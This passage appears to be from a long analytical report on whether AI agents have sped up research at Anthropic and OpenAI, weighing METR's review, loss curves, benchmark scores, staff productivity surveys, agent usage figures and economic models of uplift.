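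The estimate also depends on the choice of models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The starting date can matter even more. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated a speedup of 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which of two releases, ten weeks apart, marked the start of the new trend.

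Anthropic might also have made one large jump and then returned closer to its old pace. The jump would most likely have come with Claude Mythos Preview, an apparently much larger model that Anthropic announced in April. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the scores quite well. This is a reasonable alternative to METR's version, but it still includes a large lasting speedup. The newest internal models make a jump alone hard to believe, and Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

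Readers can check less of the argument about what is causing the speedup. METR could not publish several intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra writes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current speedup. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot see that analysis either.

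Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80 percent figure is therefore an informed opinion that outsiders must take largely on trust. More public evidence supports the factor of two, though a reader could reasonably prefer 1.5.

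Access affected what people could learn. In the public version of its August risk report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that its overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

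METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, and said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to argue that AI companies should use loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

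These differences look small. Loss is an average over tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. At a loss of 0.99, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37 percent. At 0.91 the probability is 40 percent, and at 0.76 it is 47 percent.

In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76, compared with about one year at the new rate.

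The factor of seven is large partly because the old rate was so low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for a dip with the unusually large GPT-4.5, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. Because the old rate is close to zero, dividing by it means that small changes in the early data greatly affect the factor. Different ways of fitting the trend give a factor of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

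Some of the flatness may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to guess, so a better model could have the same loss per token as a worse one. That would make the old rate look too low and the ratio too high, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

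The chart also leaves out how much compute OpenAI used to train each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against compute. Without the compute figures, an outsider cannot tell whether loss fell because researchers found better methods or because the company paid for bigger training runs.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer gw (2026) thinks OpenAI's history explains most of the break. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The next big improvement came five or six months later, which was long enough for another large training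 run. Outsiders think such a run takes three or four months.

gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it. That is a fair criticism. If gw is right, the recent gains partly belong to the two stalled years. At METR's fitted rates, loss fell by about 0.04 over those two years and by 0.12 in the following nine months. Together that is about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate.

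OpenAI's record does not separate the work of AI agents from that of people. If the fall in loss came from using up a backlog, it should slow once the backlog is gone, but if it came from better research tools, it could continue through 2027. Nine months of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why didn't the benchmarks jump as well?

If OpenAI's models had suddenly started improving seven times as fast, one would expect a break in the trend of their benchmark scores. Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, which combines results from METR's tests of public models, showed one in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents those tests and warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

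On 5 December three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which received less review than a full report. They suggested that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Pretraining loss captures only the first ability. The benchmark indexes reflect both, because models can write at length before answering. Techkoll reports the researchers' view that OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

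In an invented example, a developer's benchmark score rises by 14 points a year. In 2025, 2 points come from better prediction and 12 from better reasoning. In 2026, 8 come from prediction and 6 from reasoning. The developer's loss curve would bend sharply, but its benchmark score would keep rising in a straight line.

The explanation requires one kind of progress to have slowed about as much as the other sped up, which is a convenient coincidence. But it fits gw's account well, since a company that neglected pretraining while it worked on reasoning, then moved people and chips back to pretraining, might see roughly this pattern.

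Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve, likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised benchmark scores but hardly changed loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the change was less marked. The two companies used different test data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

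### Did Anthropic only catch up?

The best alternative to METR's explanation appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of LessWrong comments that began in 2024 and now includes one on the METR report. Public benchmark scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement thus roughly doubled once. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with Anthropic's.

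Epoch AI publishes the scores needed to check this. The table gives the average rise between pairs of released models.

| Developer | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
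| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The scores support nostalgebraist's timing. OpenAI's standard models improved at almost the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, while Anthropic's sped up by a factor of 1.7. But the rates depend heavily on the choice of models. If the last row ended with Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic's rate would be 18 points a year and its speedup would be a factor of 1.4. OpenAI's more expensive Pro models gained 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026, which looks like a second speedup. GPT-4's score is so uncertain that the true figure in the first row could be as high as 7.

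Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025 and scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best. This is one difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation of the late-2025 break. Since Anthropic had already begun using reinforcement learning for reasoning, the break would have to come from using it on a much larger scale.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about 2025 than about 2026. METR also thinks that causes other than AI were important at first, and Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research without significant help from AI. They disagree about why the pace stayed high. The sustained pace is weak evidence for AI's role, because OpenAI's faster trend also lasted, from late 2024 into 2026.

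Anthropic's loss curve is somewhat better evidence against a pure catch-up. If reinforcement learning barely changes loss, as Kaplan reports, it cannot explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster in 2026. In that case, something in pretraining must have improved too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall speedup, but this still does not show that AI agents made the improvement. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is about as good as METR's for late 2025 and weaker for 2026, when METR had evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

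Even if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labor did not cause the speedup, progress must have become easier for some other reason, and that this should also change people's forecasts.

### Who had been closer?

Several outsiders had tried to judge the pace earlier in 2026. Their estimates can be compared with METR's, which is better informed but may still be wrong.

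METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early in the year, found that this length was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. Nothing in the autumn disclosures suggests that growth had slowed at Anthropic, but the forecast also covers 2027.

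In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would manage tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate for a model released less than three months earlier was about five hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

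Epoch AI was more cautious about causes in its report of 16 April. It fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. For those three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, on which models had only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warned that the other three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

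In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at Anthropic that spring, soon after it announced Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether progress was accelerating, and that the most likely explanations for the jump were a fluke, perhaps combined with Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. Todd doubted the large productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported, and calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

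METR's October estimates imply a larger effect. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Todd was writing six months earlier about weaker models, so 1.2 may have been right at the time. Todd's guesses about what would come next were less accurate, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and the later internal models made a fluke unlikely. Catching up is still a serious possibility, at least for late 2025.

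Todd also suggested watching whether the next one or two big models scored above the ECI trend. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, starting from the first reasoning models, would have reached about 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, with a margin of error of about three points. The gap was smaller than the margin of error, so an outsider who followed this advice still could not have told by the summer whether the model was above the trend.

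Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The top of that range is at the low end of what METR considered plausible for the total speedup. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Epoch AI came closest on the benchmarks, and its straight line still fit the best public scores in mid-2026. But the line described the whole industry and did not show that one company had sped up. The closest figure for Anthropic, just below two, was in the company's private August report. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but objected that the company had not considered how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

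## Do outsiders picture an automated AI laboratory as a faster human one?

Most people's idea of research comes from laboratories where people do all the work. An outsider who applies that idea to an AI developer may assume that researchers do one task at a time, that a laboratory's effort grows with its headcount, that people's working hours set the pace, and that the staff use the same AI tools as everyone else. These assumptions are forms of mirror imaging, and each would tend to make the outsider underestimate the developer's research speed.

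OpenAI itself describes its agents in human terms. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, and it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But judging by the figures it published with the announcement, the agents' work is quite unlike an intern's.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. By October the average was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An outsider who followed only OpenAI's headcount would have missed this growth.

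Researchers get so many agent-hours by running agents side by side. In October, more than two-thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. Running several at once is much less common among the public. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

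Staff at AI companies also use far more AI than most outsiders could afford. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run the models), at the prices OpenAI charges developers. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the top tenth. OpenAI presumably pays less than its list prices, but a university laboratory would have to pay them in full. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that insiders also get new models early.

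An academic scientist's own experience with AI may be a poor guide to what an automated AI laboratory could do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot to summarize papers has seen little of what a group of coding agents can do.

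The assumption about working hours holds up better. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may have to wait until morning. People also have to check the results, and at Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

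Even so, OpenAI's researchers now depend less on whether a colleague is free. Several teams held office hours to help others with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible dangers in cybersecurity. Over the following week, it cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59 percent. Staff moved most of the work to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. An outsider might have misjudged the slowdown by picturing a research team sent home.

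### Is an agent-workday a researcher's day?

An outsider who takes the agents seriously can make the opposite mistake and count each one as a human colleague. By that method, a department of 1,000 people would have the labor of 4,100 people if it ran agents at OpenAI's August rate, and 6,700 at the October rate.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, summed across all the agents, including those that other agents start. An agent may write in ten minutes what would take a person an afternoon, or run for hours on an attempt that the researcher throws away. OpenAI's total includes both kinds of running time, so it could understate or overstate the useful work.

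The success rates suggest that much of the running time produces nothing useful. In October agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 percent in March, though some of the rise may be due to researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The investor Tunguz compares the 3.1 workdays to paying for a second and third shift, with robots that run all night and produce 50 percent scrap. His comparison usefully corrects the idea that output has tripled, but it is still modeled on a human factory, where the night shift does the same jobs as the day shift. OpenAI's agents do some parts of the research and hardly touch others.

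OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work. In January the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing much more technical support and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. That share is a rough measure, because a researcher can state an important decision in one sentence, while the code to carry it out can take thousands of lines. In interviews for OpenAI's November update, staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra, so people may not do almost all of the planning for much longer.

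The November update also included a survey of 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the alternative was no agents, this implies that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, a gain of roughly 1.7 times. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice, but 1.7 is probably much closer to the truth than 6.7.

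### METR's trial and its short life

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on uplift. It randomly decided whether sixteen experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent.

The trial was strong evidence about the AI tools of early 2025, because random assignment made the two sets of tasks comparable. A year later, however, new data in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggested that the latest tools were materially speeding developers up. METR could not say by how much, because some developers, not wanting to risk working without AI, refused to take part or held back tasks they expected it to speed up.

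For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five take 12 minutes each and the other five still take an hour each, so the total falls from ten hours to six. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will find that AI saves no time.

The trial's design also assumed that developers work on one task at a time. By 2026 many were running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done. Of the four assumptions, this one most clearly affected a measurement, and METR's own researchers pointed out the problem.

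A METR researcher looked for a cheaper way to measure how much AI speeds up work, using records of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026. The researcher had an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, then compared that with the time people actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, this pattern could reflect differences in their jobs. The researcher treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the speedup, partly because people don't give AI the tasks it does badly, so the records omit those tasks.

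METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The survey distinguished the speed of people's work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needs a dashboard, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

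The survey probably overstates the gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed answered it. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, although they may have been overcorrecting.

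Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the discrepancy is a reason to doubt people's memories. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and companies can easily run them on their own staff.

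### Two, four and twelve times at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff have reported growing productivity gains from Claude. In 2025 they told Anthropic that they used it in 60 percent of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50 percent. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 later estimated a median productivity multiplier of about 2. In early 2026, sixteen people estimated multipliers from 1.3 to 8 for Opus 4.6, with an average of 2.5. In March, 130 staff gave a median estimate of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Later in 2026 the reported figure reached about 12.

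These numbers do not form a reliable trend, because the groups differed in size and were not always typical of the staff. METR reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

Anthropic published the fourfold figure in its April *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, where it wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model. Yet The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

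Staff may also exaggerate without meaning to. They have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, which gets harder as they forget what working without it was like. They may think only of the tasks they gave to AI, and may also count work they would otherwise have skipped. In one of Anthropic's internal surveys, staff said they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude.

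However, people do not always overestimate. When METR asked several of its seven staff how much time Claude Code had saved them, all gave lower figures than the AI model's estimate. They were still guessing, but knowing about earlier mistakes may have made them more careful.

### Faster people or more people?

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt questioned the fourfold figure, complaining mainly that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what it meant. The article distinguishes several quantities that people call uplift, including serial and parallel labor acceleration.

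Serial acceleration means AI helps as much as making every employee faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel acceleration means it helps as much as hiring more people with similar skills. A fourfold serial gain is worth more than a fourfold parallel gain. Suppose a project requires eight day-long experiments, each dependent on the result of the one before. Someone working four times as fast finishes in two days. Four people working at normal speed still need eight days, because only one experiment can be done at a time. If the experiments are independent, the four people also finish in two days.

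An agent may complete a particular task faster than a person would, but much of the growth at OpenAI came from running more agents at once. An outsider who pictures a faster human laboratory will therefore overestimate how much agents help with long tasks in which each step depends on the last, and underestimate how much they help with work that researchers can split up, such as testing 50 small changes to a model's training data.

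Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Mythos was giving Anthropic a fourfold serial gain. The article's best estimate was about 1.55, with low confidence, and Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true fourfold gain would have been alarming, and Greenblatt would have cut the expected wait for an AI that could fully automate coding from four years to about 1.3.

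This argument does not prove that the staff were wrong. Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's data and reasoned partly from a prior view of what models could do, which had led to low forecasts for 2026. But the request for a clearer question was reasonable, and METR recommended much the same after its own survey.

### How four times can mean 20 percent

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that AI was speeding up the company's overall progress by 15 to 20 percent. Staff reported much larger gains, saying AI made them two or four times as productive. Timing explains part of the gap, because Amodei spoke before the March poll on Mythos Preview. It is fairer to compare his estimate with the average of 2.5 times for Opus 4.6. Most of the remaining gap could come from measuring different things, as in this invented week for one researcher.

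| Work | Hours spent | Hours it would take without AI | Value, in hours of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings, planning and other work without AI | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Important tasks done with agents | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks the researcher would otherwise have skipped | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 100 | 60 |

The researcher spent 20 hours using agents on tasks that would have taken 80 hours without them, so "four times" is accurate for those tasks. Over the whole week, the speedup was 100/40, or 2.5 times. But the extra tasks were worth much less than the time they would have taken without agents, so the researcher produced only 60/40, or 1.5 times, as much value.

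The company's progress rises by less than that, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up half of a project's time, an uplift of 1.5 makes the project only 1.2 times as fast, which is the top of Amodei's range.

The example shows only that the numbers are compatible; either could still be inaccurate. Amodei did not publish a calculation, and a chief executive's estimate is also a self-report. By October, when the models were much stronger, METR thought the overall pace of progress had roughly doubled. The later staff figure of 12 is harder to explain. If it were a true serial gain, Greenblatt's method of converting uplift would imply that the pace had almost tripled.

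Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses another measure, the share of research that AI performs. Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, which avoids asking staff to guess their own productivity. But the company relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure research speed. If Claude had done that 26 percent without taking up anyone's time, and had helped with nothing else, people could have finished all the work in 74 percent of the time, or 1.35 times as fast.

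### Forecasters who model automation

Many forecasters could fairly object that they do not picture a human laboratory. The AI Futures Project, for example, has a model of how AI progress changes as AI takes over research. Greenblatt uses a simplified version, and a METR researcher has published another. Greenblatt's version treats labor and computing power for experiments as separate inputs, so adding agents does not speed up research in proportion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months, which they could not show if they assumed that research would go on as it did when people did all of it.

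Less formal writers can avoid the mistake too. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* first describes the leading laboratories in human terms, with "workforces" that grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, but then considers how much the extra workers would add. It starts from Amodei's figure that human researchers make AI training about 400 percent more efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the gain might be 4,000 percent if the human researchers had missed many easy improvements. The author thinks this unlikely and suggests that the rate might only double, or rise by a fifth to 480 percent. People would also still have to argue over how to allocate chips.

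The objection is largely right about specialist forecasters, who have replaced the habits of human laboratories with stated assumptions that others can dispute. But they still need a figure for current uplift, which they usually express as how many times faster employees work. If the staff who supply that figure were thinking only of their coding tasks, a forecaster who treats it as a serial gain will predict progress that is much too fast.

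There is less evidence about what other outsiders, such as officials and journalists, assume. Those who watch headcount or remember the 19 percent slowdown may well underestimate the pace, but a low estimate is not in itself a sign of mirror imaging. Greenblatt, for example, modeled automation explicitly and still expected too small a speedup for 2026.

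## Can research speed be inferred from computing power, code and spending?

Staff are poor judges of their own productivity, so some researchers have tried to calculate research speed from things a company can count, such as lines of code, chips or dollars. Their answers depend heavily on how they convert these counts into an amount of research.

### From lines of code to research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this would mean for a researcher's total output. Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results. In the simplest version of the model,

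uplift = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output rose and β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83, counted as a serial gain.

Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22. The uplift depends more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding. Kwa used 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If β were a third, the uplift would be 2, and if it were 0.7, the uplift would be 4.3.

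Extra code may be of little use to a researcher who has no time to plan more experiments. Kwa tested this objection with a more general formula and got almost the same answer. If code is of little use without more planning, researchers should move time from coding to planning. To merge eight times as much code in less time, they must be coding extremely fast. In one such case they code 23 times as fast, spend 17 percent of their time on it, and have an uplift of 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, they should spend more time coding. In an example of this, they code only 4.8 times as fast but for 83 percent of their time, and the uplift is 2.91. The results are this close partly by luck, because the effect of how easily code replaces other work nearly cancels out when M is about 7.4.

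The model's main weakness is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value. People also use agents to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, for example, someone might redo a project's entire statistical method to check one result.

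Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, supposed that AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and that, after correcting for length, about half of the remaining code has very little value. The eightfold increase then shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only 1.6.

| Assumption about the new code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
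| As concise and useful as the old code | 2.83 |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.33–2.66 |
| As in the row above, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08 |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long, and half the rest is nearly worthless | 1.6 |

Kwa answers that AI code cannot have become much wordier during 2026. Code per contributor was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. This argument is more convincing about the code's length than about its value, since people may write more code that is unimportant as code gets easier to write. Anthropic's count also covers contributors in general, so some of the increase may be in products the company sells. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but Rush's doubts seem strong enough that an outsider should not rule out a figure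 below 2.

OpenAI's figures give another reason for caution, because code output can keep rising after the number of experiments levels off. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), the charts that OpenAI published in November show that researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900 percent since July and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Kwa's formula would still give an uplift of 2.83. Grendel1209 thinks the flat experiment count is evidence against METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled. This evidence is fairly weak, because researchers may have run larger or better-chosen experiments, and because the number they can run depends on how many chips they have.

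Kwa converts uplift into research speed using Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the pace of research is roughly labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. Kwa uses this to reconcile the estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling.

### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works backward, asking how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress there.

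A model's capability depends on how much compute the developer uses to train it and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Both normally improve every year. If only the algorithms start improving faster, they have to more than double their pace to double the pace of the whole. Suppose algorithms account for a share s of normal progress. To double overall progress, they have to improve faster by a factor of

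1 + 1/s

If overall progress doubles while the part not due to algorithms continues at its normal rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by a factor of 3 if algorithms account for half of normal progress, or 2.5 if they account for two-thirds. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

Kwa says that compute is tripling every year. Epoch AI's review of research on software progress gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Both kinds of growth compound, so their shares of progress have to be compared using logarithms. At the best guess, algorithms and data account for 68 percent of progress, and they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace if compute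 growth stayed the same. This 2.5 becomes 2.3 at one end of the interval and 3.6 at the other, so the estimate holds up reasonably well.

The next step depends much more on assumptions. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is labor^0.5 × compute^0.5. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so Anthropic would need four to nine times the labor to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

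Nobody outside the companies knows labor's true share. If it is a, labor has to rise by the speedup raised to the power 1/a.

| Labor's share (a) | Labor needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times | 39 times |
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 9.9 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
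| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, and a company that moves faster uses them up sooner. Before AI helped much, Anthropic could offset this by hiring people and buying chips. Its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labor just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the necessary uplift, again a serial gain, may be about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

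Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. The match is weak evidence, because the calculation could have matched almost any figure the staff gave. METR's plausible range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused all of the speedup, algorithms account for half to two-thirds of progress, and labor matters as much as compute, that range implies 2.1 to 25 times the labor, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Modest errors multiply from one step to the next, as they did in the bomber forecasts of the 1950s.

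The same calculation can be run in reverse from Kwa's estimate. With equal shares, 2.83 times the labor makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast and speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, well below METR's central estimate of two. Part of the difference may come from timing, since Kwa used figures from the spring and METR's assessment ran until late October. AI may also have started helping with more than code, or causes other than AI may explain more of the speedup than METR thinks. If AI did cause most of the doubling, Cotra is right that researchers have sped up by much more than a factor of two, though the evidence does not support a figure as precise as ten.

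### Does scarce compute set a ceiling?

Some people expect limited compute to stop research from speeding up much further. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. Past a certain point, extra labor may only add to the queue of ideas waiting for chips to test them.

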